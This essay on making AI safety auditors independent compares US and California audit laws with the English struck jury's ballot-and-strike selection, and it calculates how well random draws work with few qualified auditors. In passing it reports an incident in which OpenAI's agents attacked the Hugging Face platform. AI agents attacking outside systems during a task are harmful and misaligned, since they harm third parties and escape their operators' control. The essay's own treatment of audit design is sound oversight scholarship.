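# Choosing AI auditors by ballot and strike: what the English struck jury can and cannot offer

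## How AI auditors are chosen and paid today

An AI auditor is an outside organisation that uses non-public information to examine an AI company's safety and security claims and practices. The company usually picks the auditor, pays it, and controls much of what it sees. English courts once formed some juries by having an official list more names than the case needed. Each side could object that a person was unfit to serve, and each side then struck names until a smaller group remained. The question is whether those steps would make AI auditors more independent of the companies they examine when few organisations are qualified to do the work.

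### What an auditor does, and what can bend its findings

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify the claims made by developers of the most capable ("frontier") models and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would also look at the company as a whole, since a model that is never released to the public can still cause harm inside the company.

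How much an audit can establish depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" and place the best current practice at level one, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor at level four could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level three or four. What an audit finds today therefore depends a good deal on how hard the auditor is willing to press the company.

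Independence means freedom from ties or pressures that would bias an auditor's findings. Ties include owning shares in the developer or having worked there last year. Pressure can exist without any tie, and it comes from three sources. Whoever selects the auditor can choose a lenient one, whoever pays can stop paying, and whoever holds the records can hand them over slowly, in part, or under conditions that make them hard to use. A reform can address one of these problems and leave the others in place. For example, a state could choose the auditor but still make the developer pay, and an auditor with a guaranteed income could still be denied access to records.

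Auditor shopping, the practice of seeking out the auditor most likely to approve, happens at the selection stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five auditors are qualified, each has a 30 percent chance of approving a particular weak safety case, and their judgements are independent. An auditor picked at random would approve it 30 percent of the time. A developer that could learn every auditor's leaning in advance would have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, chance of finding at least one willing to approve. With only two auditors, the chance would be 51 percent. Real developers know less than this, so their advantage would be smaller. Even if no one is bribed and all five auditors report exactly what they believe, the result still favours the developer because it chose whom to ask.

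(A small market limits shopping, on these numbers. It also leaves each auditor with fewer clients to fall back on if it loses one.)

### Illinois: an annual audit by a firm of the developer's choosing

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

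Under section 10(d), a large developer "shall annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. So the developer chooses its own auditor. The auditor must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who know the safety of frontier models. No official approves the choice, and section 10(d) does not provide a list of auditors, limit how many years in a row the same firm may serve, or require anyone to explain a change of auditor.

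It has two rules on money. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. These rules cover shareholdings and bonuses for a clean report, but they do much less to protect an auditor's chance of being rehired. An auditor that writes a harsh report in 2028 collects its full fee but may lose the 2029 contract. A court might treat that loss as payment conditional on results, but a developer can nearly always point to some other reason for switching firms.

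The Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. For security, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, allow review only on its own premises, and impose confidentiality terms. There are good reasons for these limits, since a careless auditor could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model, but they also let the developer control the conditions under which it is audited.

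The auditor also has to list its personnel and disclose their conflicts of interest, but it does so in the finished report, when it is too late for anyone to usefully object to who did the work. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

### The FRONTIER Act: a licence first, then the developer's pick

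The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that has not become law, would create two kinds of audit under its text dated 22 July 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI was still urging Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

The first kind, in section 4(c), follows the Illinois wording closely. A large developer would hire a third party every year to check whether it had complied with its own published framework, under the same two rules about financial interests and payment. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The right of access is somewhat stronger than in Illinois, since access must be timely and covers personnel and systems as well as documents.

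Section 5 goes further for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and practices are good enough, a harder question than whether the developer followed them. It would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A developer could still withhold something, but each report would have to describe any material limit on the IVO's access.

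Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. Section 3(c) calls for rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing an IVO's funding sources. A licence could be revoked if a change compromised the IVO's independence. It could also be revoked if models the IVO had verified failed, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer then ignored. An IVO that verified models too leniently would therefore put its whole business at risk.

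How much this would deter depends on whether failures come to light and whether the Under Secretary acts on them. Lawsuits would add little deterrence because the bill shields licensed IVOs from claims over catastrophic harm. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

The very large developer still chooses its own IVO from those that are licensed, and section 5 sets no term after which it must change IVOs. Its choice might also be extremely limited at first. The duty to retain an IVO takes effect a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, so in principle only one IVO could be available when the deadline arrives.

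Section 5(h) comes closest to letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor. The Under Secretary could at any time require a developer "to obtain an ad hoc assessment", or require "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report, for purposes that include reproducing or validating earlier findings. For an ad hoc assessment, the developer would presumably do the hiring again. But "a licensed IVO" is not limited to the one the developer retained, so the government could apparently send a different organisation to repeat the work. If so, the power matters a good deal, because an auditor that expects a second opinion has a reason to be careful. However, section 5(h) does not settle who would pay for the extra assessment, and officials would probably use the power mostly when they already had doubts.

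Section 7 suggests that the drafters did not think licensing would be enough. It would require the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office, to report every year on the IVO market. The report would count the licensed IVOs, assess their capacity and the barriers to entry, evaluate how independent they are from the industry and what threatens that independence, and recommend changes. Once developers had been choosing their IVOs for some time, Congress would thus get regular evidence on whether this was doing harm.

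### California: standards and a register, with no duty to hire

Under California's main frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) regard the law as a first step and conclude that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that begin to do this.

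SB 813 governs which organizations may call themselves independent verification organizations (IVOs) in California. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant's operations and management are independent of the company it assesses, and whether it reaches its conclusions free of that company's control. The company may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the results.

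Under section 8898.4, developers do not have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. They have a reason to do so, however, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact of an audit in accordance with a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that hires an auditor partly to have evidence for court has an interest in which auditor it gets.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, no unregistered person may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning one that assesses controls or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors register mainly by supplying information: a business name, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The law separately requires the members of each audit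 team to have the necessary skills between them, but registration does not prove that the state has tested for those skills.

Its independence rules are more specific than those in Illinois. An auditor may not audit its own work. It also may not take an engagement if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the matter under audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their profession's code instead.

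The rule against auditors taking jobs with the developer became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred an auditor from accepting employment with the developer for 12 months after finishing an audit. The enacted law forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so someone could sign the report, then negotiate a job with the developer and start work within days.

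The register may also have the unintended effect of making auditor shopping easier. The agency will publish each auditor's operating procedure, with trade secrets redacted, and SB 813 has IVOs submit yearly summaries of their methods to the agency and the legislature. This openness helps outsiders judge auditors, but it also helps developers compare them before choosing one. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further standards of independence, but these would govern how auditors behave. Only a broader reading would let the agency use them to assign auditors to developers.

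The public argument over the two laws was about other issues. OpenAI supported both. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it expected separate Californian rules to make regulation more fragmented while national and international standards were still developing.

A newer Californian bill, the Assure Act, could change more. It would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) adds that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. The bill was first reported on 7 December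 2026 and is still far from becoming law. The auditors' independence would depend largely on who chooses them. An auditor that works on site all year sees far more than one that visits, but it also depends more on the goodwill of the people around it. If the developer also picked the auditor, the bill would improve access but could make the problem of selection worse.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study and recommend a licensing scheme for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and legislators could have a bill before them in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers sign it to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. It calls for signatories to appoint independent external evaluators but makes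 an allowance for those that search and cannot find a qualified one.

### Engagements before the laws take effect

Until these duties begin, developers and auditors mostly settle terms between themselves. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who grant access to non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers, and whether its results are published. An outsider reading a favourable report therefore has little way of knowing whether another assessor reached a different view, or whether the developer steered the assessment away from its own weaknesses.

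The best-known recent case followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, published a brief investigation the next month. Such investigations depend on detailed records of what the agents did, which the public does not have. The Illinois duty would not take effect for more than a year and Newsom had not yet signed the Californian laws, so none of them governed who chose the investigator, who paid, or what it could see. A developer facing a less public incident could have refused an outside investigation.

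The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois wording and testified for the Californian bills, puts some faith in reputation. It compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which risk their reputations on every set of accounts they sign, and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. That collapse may well frighten other firms, but the risk of it did not stop Andersen. A bad audit also harms an auditor's reputation only if somebody discovers it, which could take a long time with AI because so much of the evidence is confidential.

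Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors in either direction, a stricter position than the one California ended up with. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the problem at first hand and also have a stake in demand for the service.

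One proposed answer to auditor shopping is to standardize the terms of engagement. If every contract gave the auditor the same access, the same freedom to set the scope and the same right to publish, a developer could no longer shop around for softer terms. That would remove much of what a developer can shop for. But auditors would still differ in how strictly they judge the same evidence, and a developer that keeps the right to choose could still pick a lenient one.

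## How the English struck jury worked

In England, striking names was the usual way to form a special jury, made up of men of higher rank than ordinary jurors. Either side could ask for one, except in felony trials. A court officer produced 48 names, each side struck 12 without giving reasons, and 12 of the remaining 24 heard the case. Until 1825 the officer picked the 48 himself. After that he usually had to draw them from a box, because Parliament had come to think that no officer, however honest, could pick a jury without arousing suspicion.

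### Forty-eight names picked by an officer

Nobody knows when the practice began. William Forsyth, in the Victorian legal history *History of Trial by Jury*, repeats the judges' guess that it grew out of trials before the full courts at Westminster. He also found a petition of 1450 for jurors with lands worth £20 a year. The first statute to mention special juries, passed in 1730 (3 Geo. II c. 25), referred to them as already well known. Any plaintiff, prosecutor or defendant could have one by applying, and the court had to strike it in the way courts "usually" did, which the statute did not spell out.

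Under a court rule of 1696, an officer called the master had to tell the attorneys on both sides to attend when he took 48 names from the freeholders' book (the county's list of property owners). If only one attorney came, he struck 12 names and the master struck another 12 for the absent side, so neither side could delay the case by staying away.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham described the later practice, from the parish lists to the seated jury, in *The Elements of the Art of Packing, as Applied to Special Juries* (1821). Constables listed the men in each township who owned enough property to serve. The sheriff combined their lists and picked out the men listed as "Esquire", since only they could sit on special juries. In Middlesex there were about 400 such men by one of Bentham's figures and 1,100 by another. For each case an officer of the court chose 48 of them. In the King's Bench,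 which tried political cases, this officer was the Master of the Crown Office or his clerk. In the Exchequer, which tried tax and smuggling cases, it was the Deputy Remembrancer.

After the strikes, the sheriff summoned all 24 people left on the list, because some would not come. The first 12 on the list who came formed the jury. If fewer than 12 came, ordinary jurors already at the court took the empty seats.

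Special jurors earned far more than ordinary ones, who got eightpence. Special jurors' fees had no limit until an Act of 1751 (24 Geo. II c. 18), which included a complaint about "great and extravagant fees", capped them at a guinea (21 shillings) per case. That was still more than thirty times the ordinary rate, and a man who sat in three short cases in one day could earn three guineas.

The court decided after the trial which side should pay the extra cost, although in Crown cases the Crown's share came out of taxes. Forsyth puts the average cost of a special jury at about £25, and the guineas paid to the jurors would account for half of that. The expense probably kept special juries out of small disputes, even though anyone could ask for one.

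### Bentham's guinea men

Bentham took up the subject in 1809, after *The Times* reported that about 26 printers and publishers had faced prosecution over a single pamphlet by an army officer. The charge in such cases was seditious libel, which judges defined broadly. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, had told one jury that it was a crime to bring the government "into disesteem" by ridicule or abuse. A defendant's best hope was therefore a jury willing to resist the judge. Bentham had assumed that jurors changed from case to case more or less by chance, but after reading a book by a former sheriff he concluded that this was not true of special juries.

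Bentham charged that the officers "packed" these juries, meaning that they chose men who would give the verdict the authorities wanted. The officer worked under the judge and knew the men on his short list. People at the time called the regular jurors the "Guinea corps" or "guinea men". A juror who enjoyed earning guineas knew that the officer could leave him off the next list, and that nobody would tell him why or even that it had happened. So he had a reason to guess what powerful people wanted and vote that way, even without bribes or instructions. Bentham thought the juror's position was worse than that of a government employee whom a minister can dismiss at will, because a dismissal at least attracts attention. An AI auditor hoping for next year's contract is in a similar position to the juror.

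Bentham estimated that Middlesex had about 200 special jury cases a year, which would have paid jurors 2,400 guineas in total. Shared equally among 400 men, that would be only six guineas each. If a hypothetical 50 men had filled every seat, they would have averaged 48 guineas each. As evidence that men wanted the work, Bentham cited more than 100 "respectable persons" who had asked one of the sheriffs, within part of a single year, to put them on the list, although he had no power to do so.

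Strikes gave little protection against an officer who controlled the whole list. Suppose 36 of his 48 men were reliable supporters of the Crown. The Crown could strike the other 12, the defendant could strike 12 of the supporters, and the remaining 24 would all be reliable. Bentham argued that if the officer had picked all 48 to suit himself, it made no difference to him which 12 served.

He also thought the unanimity rule made corruption easier. Courts confined jurors in discomfort until they agreed, so one bribed juror who could hold out longer than the others might decide the verdict. This argument is weaker, because an honest juror could hold out just as well. Bentham says at the start of his book that he would have refused to convict the journalist William Cobbett of libel, and that a few such refusals might push Parliament into changing the law. Unanimity made it easier to buy an acquittal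 but harder to pack a jury for a conviction, since the officer had to keep out every man who might refuse to convict.

### How much of the charge holds up

Bentham's best evidence is an exchange of letters from April 1808. Sir Richard Phillips, a bookseller who was then one of the sheriffs of London and Middlesex, complained to Sir Archibald Macdonald, the Chief Baron (senior judge) of the Exchequer, that special juries consisted of "nearly the same individuals in every cause, for terms and years together". Phillips wrote that as the officer called over the names, the Crown's solicitor could say who would attend and who would not, and that the men he said would attend were often the same from jury to jury. Phillips blamed carelessness and said he did not suspect the judges, but he thought the practice conflicted with an Act of George II's reign.

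Macdonald answered within a week and did not deny any of it. In more than 24 years as a law officer and judge, he wrote, he had never seen the "least inconvenience" from the way these juries were struck. Gentlemen had complained in court about having to travel fifteen miles, and nobody could predict how long an Exchequer case would last, so he thought men who lived near London had to be summoned to get a full jury. Experienced jurors also helped, because revenue cases depended on how particular trades made their goods, and a new jury had to learn this from the beginning. He added that he had disagreed with few verdicts, and that in those the jury had favoured the defendant.

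Bentham answered most of these points. He said that special jurors were paid guineas to travel fifteen miles, while ordinary jurors in Yorkshire or Devon travelled further for eightpence, and that it was the judge's job to explain the manufacturing. If a jury did need years of practice, he argued, it was in effect a permanent board, which only Parliament had the right to create.

Bentham dismissed Macdonald's point about experience too easily. A juror who has sat through two trials about distilling will probably follow the third better, whatever the judge tells him. The same is true of an auditor who has spent a year learning how a developer runs its systems, and any scheme that changes auditors often will lose some of that knowledge.

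The letters show that the same men served repeatedly in the Exchequer and that the Crown's solicitor influenced who they were, but they do not show why. Convenience could explain much of this, since an officer who needs 12 men to turn up will naturally call those who came last time. Macdonald's record of verdicts is consistent with either packing or convenience. Juries sometimes found for defendants against the judge's view, so they were not wholly obedient. But Macdonald agreed with every verdict they gave for the Crown, as one would expect with either a packed jury or a good one. He was also not a detached witness, since as Attorney General in 1792 he had started 19 prosecutions for libel.

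The evidence is much thinner for the King's Bench, where the libel trials took place. Bentham conceded that no judge there had ever avowed the practice. He argued that the King's Bench officer had the same power over the list, that he could ask his colleague in the Exchequer for reliable names, and that he would do so as soon as it became necessary. This shows that the officer had the opportunity and a motive to pack juries, but not that he did. Convictions do not prove it either, because on Bentham's own account the law was so vague, and judges directed juries so firmly, that even an unpacked jury would have found it hard to acquit. Some special juries did acquit. In December 1817 the government prosecuted the publisher William Hone for three parodies on three successive days, and a different special jury acquitted him each day.

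It was also hard to disqualify a juror for bias, as a trial at Warwick in 1820 shows. *Subduing the Jury*, by the historian E. P. Thompson in the London Review of Books, describes the case. The defendants included Major John Cartwright, a campaigner for parliamentary reform, and T. J. Wooler, who edited a radical paper. They had joined a campaign in which Birmingham, which had no seat in Parliament, elected its own "representative". A special jury convicted them of conspiracy. Wooler wanted to ask the jurors whether they had already expressed an opinion on the case, but the court refused. On appeal, Chief Justice Abbott held that hostility to radicals in general did not disqualify a juror. The defence had to prove that the juror had already made up his mind about these particular defendants, using evidence other than his own answers.

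Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, later told the Commons that the county had returned only 54 men qualified for special juries, apart from the grand jury that had approved the charge. An officer who needed 48 names could leave out only six. He had little need to pack the jury, and drawing the names by lot would have done little for the defendants, because nearly all the qualified men were gentlemen of the kind that Cartwright's movement alarmed. The defendants' twelve strikes could remove only the most hostile of them.

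### The ballot of 1825

Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that when Peel introduced his reform on 9 March 1825, he appealed both to people who thought the old method of choosing juries was open to abuse and to people who thought it was defective in theory but safe in practice because the officers were so respectable. He did not accuse anyone of packing juries. Another MP, Stephen Lushington, said that even doubt about how the courts chose juries did harm.

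Henry Brougham, a leading lawyer in the Commons, developed the point in May. According to Hansard, he praised the Master of the Crown Office as a man nobody could suspect, but argued that people would still suspect any selection an officer made, however scrupulous the officer was. The Master himself had said about three years earlier that no one would welcome the change more than he would, and he had good reason to, because an honest official with this power cannot prove that he has not misused it.

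Under the new law, the sheriff made a list each year of the men in the county who qualified for special juries. Peel planned to list them alphabetically, number them, and put cards with the same numbers into "a box or glass". Forsyth describes the rest as it worked a few decades later. The officer shook the box and drew 48 tickets in front of the under-sheriff and both sides' attorneys. Either side could object that a man was unfit to serve. If it proved this objection, which lawyers called an objection for incapacity, the officer substituted another name to keep the list at 48.

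Each side struck 12 names before the same officer on a later day, and the sheriff summoned the other 24. A party who suspected a juror of bias could still challenge him at the trial, but only once a full jury had appeared. Abbott's ruling of 1821 narrowly limited such challenges.

Other legislatures specified details that Forsyth omits. One law in the Maryland State Archives required a clerk to shake the box thoroughly and draw 48 ballots one at a time, in front of a judge and any members of the public who wished to watch. The opening in the lid was just wide enough for a hand, and the clerk could not look inside. Under one colonial statute, the party who had asked for the jury struck the first name, and the two sides then took turns until each had struck 12. In Hong Kong the struck names went back into the box, so those men could still be drawn for future cases.

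Members of Parliament already knew the idea from the committees that judged disputed elections. Under an Act of 1770, the Commons drew 49 members by lot for such a committee, and the two sides struck names alternately until 13 remained. Peel compared the jury draw to this ballot in Hansard's *Juries Empanelling Bill*, which records an earlier attempt at the reform.

Bentham had recommended much the same for juries. He wanted jurors to be selected by lot first, and the two sides to correct the selection afterwards so that their "opposite partialities" would cancel out. He also wanted to stop the parties from knowing in advance who their jurors would be, but Parliament did not adopt this, and both sides had the names well before the trial. That gave them time to look into each man and use their strikes sensibly, but also time to approach him. Forsyth quotes a letter from the reign of Henry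 VII in which a lawyer urges a client to have someone work "privily" on any jurors who might be friendly.

In a civil case, the officer could still pick the 48 by the old method if both sides agreed in writing. The parties to several commercial cases could also agree to share one jury, which kept some of the experience that Macdonald had valued. In criminal cases, and wherever the Crown was the plaintiff, the ballot was compulsory. The distinction makes sense because two merchants who both trust an officer lose little by letting him choose, but a man the government is prosecuting should not have to rely on a government officer.

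The ballot stopped officers from rewarding the guinea men by calling them again, because jurors' names were now drawn from a box, though the fee stayed at a guinea. But the Crown's solicitor, who took part in case after case, could still strike a man whose last verdict had displeased him. This would rarely matter to a juror on a list of several hundred names, since he would not be drawn often. On a list of 54, he would be drawn in nearly every case and would have reason to care what the solicitor thought of him. Peel's law also lengthened the lists by opening special juries to bankers and merchants, but the jurors were still well-off.

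### Abolition in England and survival in America

Parliament soon moved away from forming a fresh special jury for every case. A companion measure, printed in vLex's *Assizes (Ireland) Act 1825*, became law on the same day as the English Act, 22 June 1825, and brought parts of Irish jury law into line with Britain's. By 1853 Ireland had a simpler system. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Common Law Procedure Amendment Act (Ireland) 1853*, the sheriff summoned one group of special jurors, no more than 48 in country areas, to try all the special jury cases at a sitting. The parties kept their existing right to challenge individual jurors. Using one group was presumably cheaper, but it meant that the same few dozen men heard every case on the list. In London and Middlesex a party could still apply to have a jury struck in the old way.

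Special juries lasted in England for almost another century, by which time civil juries of any kind had become uncommon. Hansard's *Juries Act 1825*, an index of debates, lists a Commons debate of 14 February 1949 on a clause headed "Abolition of special juries". The resulting Act abolished them everywhere except in the City of London, which kept them for commercial cases until 1971. The official text of the *Juries Act 1825* now omits sections 30 to 49. Only section 29 remains, which requires the Crown to give a reason when it challenges a juror.

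American courts adopted the English methods but also let lawyers question possible jurors at length, which English judges had largely stopped by 1848. Thompson notes that choosing a jury in England rarely took an hour, while the trial of the Haymarket anarchists in Chicago in the 1880s involved 21 days of questioning and 981 possible jurors.

Some states also kept the struck jury by name. New Jersey used one in a murder case that reached the US Supreme Court as *Brown v. New Jersey* in 1899. The trial court selected 96 names, each side struck 24, and the clerk drew the jury from a box containing the remaining 48. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that the Constitution did not require states to follow common-law jury procedures. Because New Jersey held the draw after the strikes, an official still chose the initial list of names. Parliament had given up that part of the old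 English method for criminal cases in 1825.

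## The list of candidates and the random draw

A ballot prevents any one person from choosing the names, but it can only draw from a list that somebody has made. Peel's reform stopped the Master of the Crown Office from picking the names but left the sheriff in charge of the county's list. Whoever keeps the register of AI auditors who go into the draw would have comparable power.

Suppose a register holds 12 auditors, six strict and six lenient. A random draw will pick a lenient auditor half the time. If the keeper of the register drops three of the strict auditors, the chance rises to two-thirds, although the draw is still fair.

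The keeper would still have less room for favouritism than the Master had. It would act before anyone knew which developer would draw which names, and an exclusion that helped one developer would apply to all the others. A law could also require it to give reasons for every exclusion and let the excluded auditor appeal, whereas a special juror whom the Master stopped calling got neither reasons nor an appeal.

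### Who would keep the register, and who would be on it

California will have a register of auditors by January 2029, but auditors will join it mainly by supplying information about themselves. That may be good enough for a directory from which developers choose, since they can at least avoid an incompetent auditor. It would be a poor list for a random draw, which needs a stricter entry test because the developer has to accept the result.

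The licence in the FRONTIER Act comes closer. Under the U.S. House text, an applicant would have to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them, and how it would update its methods as models changed. The plan would also name any subcontractors and describe the staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every element adequate, and could take advice from expert panels on particular catastrophic risks. But the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, so a government that wanted its AI companies to move faster, or to punish one of them, could influence the register.

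The non-profit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would be more independent of any single government. They suggest that several governments could appoint and remove its board members, that many of those members should come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and that its funding should come from several sources. It looks like the best body to keep a register, but it does not exist and would take time to build.

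An association of auditors could start sooner. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Its members can probably judge who is competent to do the work better than any official can. But they would also be deciding whether to admit their own competitors, and a short register means more business for everyone already on it.

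Whoever keeps the register has to decide whether to list individuals, organisations or both. Brundage and colleagues would certify individuals first. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Further endorsements might cover capability evaluation, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its makers intend), control (whether safeguards hold if the model pursues other goals), information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. An organisation would qualify through its certified staff and its quality management systems.

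Some auditors would ask for more than that. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs every role the development team has, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. Few specialist organisations could do this alone. They could register as consortia, but that would shorten the list, since 12 organisations in teams of three make only four entries.

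### How many names a draw needs

The English numbers show the basic sum: 24 men to summon, plus 12 strikes for each side, made 48 names. In general, to appoint *p* auditors with *s* strikes a side takes *p* + 2*s* eligible names. If a share *c* of the names drawn then falls to objections, such as a conflict of interest, the official has to draw about

(*p* + 2*s*) / (1 − *c*)

names to have enough left. For a single auditor, rounding up, this gives:

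| Strikes a side | Eligible names needed | Names to draw if a quarter fall to objections | If half fall | If three-quarters fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 28 |

Nobody knows the right value of *c* for AI auditors, and half is a rough guess. The value matters a good deal because if objections remove three-quarters of the names, allowing each side even one strike requires 12 names.

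These figures are also averages. If each name has an even chance of being removed by an objection, a draw of exactly six will leave fewer than three eligible names about a third of the time. Drawing nine cuts that risk to about 9 percent. The English practice of drawing a substitute after each successful objection uses fewer names, and it works as long as names remain in the box.

The harder problem is that several developers will need auditors at the same time, since the laws set the same deadlines for all of them. Suppose five developers come to a register of 12 in the same month, each auditor can take one client, and half the auditors are ineligible for any given developer. If the official gives each developer a separate set of names, each set needs six names to leave three eligible auditors, enough for one strike a side and one appointment. The five developers would need 30 names, and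 the register would run out after the second. Even if every auditor were eligible, they would need 15.

The lists could overlap instead, so that every developer draws from all 12. The strikes would leave each with one auditor, but some of these would be the same auditor. If each developer is equally likely to end up with any of the 12, the chance that all five get different ones is

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / 12⁵ ≈ 0.38.

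So in about 62 percent of rounds, at least two developers would be competing for the same auditor.

Taking the developers one at a time avoids such clashes. The first draws from 12 names and the fifth from the eight that remain, of which about four will be eligible. That is enough for one strike a side, which needs three names, but not for two, which needs five. With two strikes a side, the register would on average fall short from the fourth developer onwards. The order of the developers would therefore matter, and it would be sensible to settle that by lot too.

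Even if there are enough auditors to fill every list, a register this small weakens the ballot. The fifth developer's list would contain three of only four possible names, so anyone could more or less guess it beforehand. If the developer that drew first had six eligible auditors, each would appear on its list about every other year. Those auditors would have reason to care what the developer thought of them, much like a special juror in a county with 54 names.

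### How many auditors there are

A register of 12 is not a pessimistic assumption. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI for safety had "only a few hundred full-time employees" between them. They estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart had substantially fewer resources.

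Much of this capacity is therefore in government institutes, which might not want to enter a draw for commercial work, or might have to put their own governments' requests first. Most of the private organisations are specialists. Apollo concentrates on deception by models, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods that look inside a model instead of only testing its answers. If the register admitted only organisations that could audit every kind of risk, it could be almost empty.

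Counting teams instead of organisations would produce more names. If an audit takes ten people, an organisation with 50 staff could in principle enter five teams. But the teams would share an employer, a source of income and any conflict of interest, so entering all five would mostly make that organisation more likely to be drawn, rather than give the developer five independent chances of a different auditor.

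Brundage and colleagues think existing organisations could not immediately meet demand if every frontier developer wanted an audit at the highest levels of assurance, but they expect broad coverage at the lower levels to be achievable. Ordinary security auditing is already a mature business, so large firms could do that part of the work. Universities have many people with the technical skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students, postdocs and professors to work on audits. Outside income might attract them, although some will hope to work for a developer later.

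Demand for auditors is growing too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that they were slowing down. According to Krywko, finding enough qualified people remains a problem. An evaluator who works full-time inside one developer cannot audit another, so year-round placements would leave fewer people on the register available than annual visits would.

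Auditors on the register may also be unwilling to take some jobs. Evaluators currently choose which developers to assess, partly by how risky a system is and how much they expect to learn. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may decline the riskiest systems for fear of being sued, because their fees are small compared with the possible liability. If auditors could refuse a draw without giving a reason, the ballot would be much less effective, because an auditor that did not want to offend a particular developer could say it was busy, and the developer would get a different one.

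### California's medical evaluators

The closest working example is California's workers' compensation system, which pays for medical treatment, lost wages and lasting disability after an injury at work. Workers and employers' insurers often disagree about whether a job caused an injury, how disabling it is, or what treatment the worker will need. A doctor called a Qualified Medical Evaluator examines the worker and writes a report. The two sides may use the report to settle, or a judge may rely on it.

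Each side used to hire its own evaluator, and the two reports could contradict each other. California abandoned these "dueling" evaluators in 2004, according to the State Auditor's *Department of Industrial Relations* (2019). It now uses a random draw followed by strikes.

California's Division of Workers' Compensation keeps the register. The entry rules, set out in its *Proposed Qualified Medical Provider (QME) Process Regulations May 2026* (2026), require a licence, an exam, a course of at least 16 hours on writing reports, and disclosure of financial interests. With some exceptions, evaluators must also spend at least a third of their practice time treating patients. Appointments last two years.

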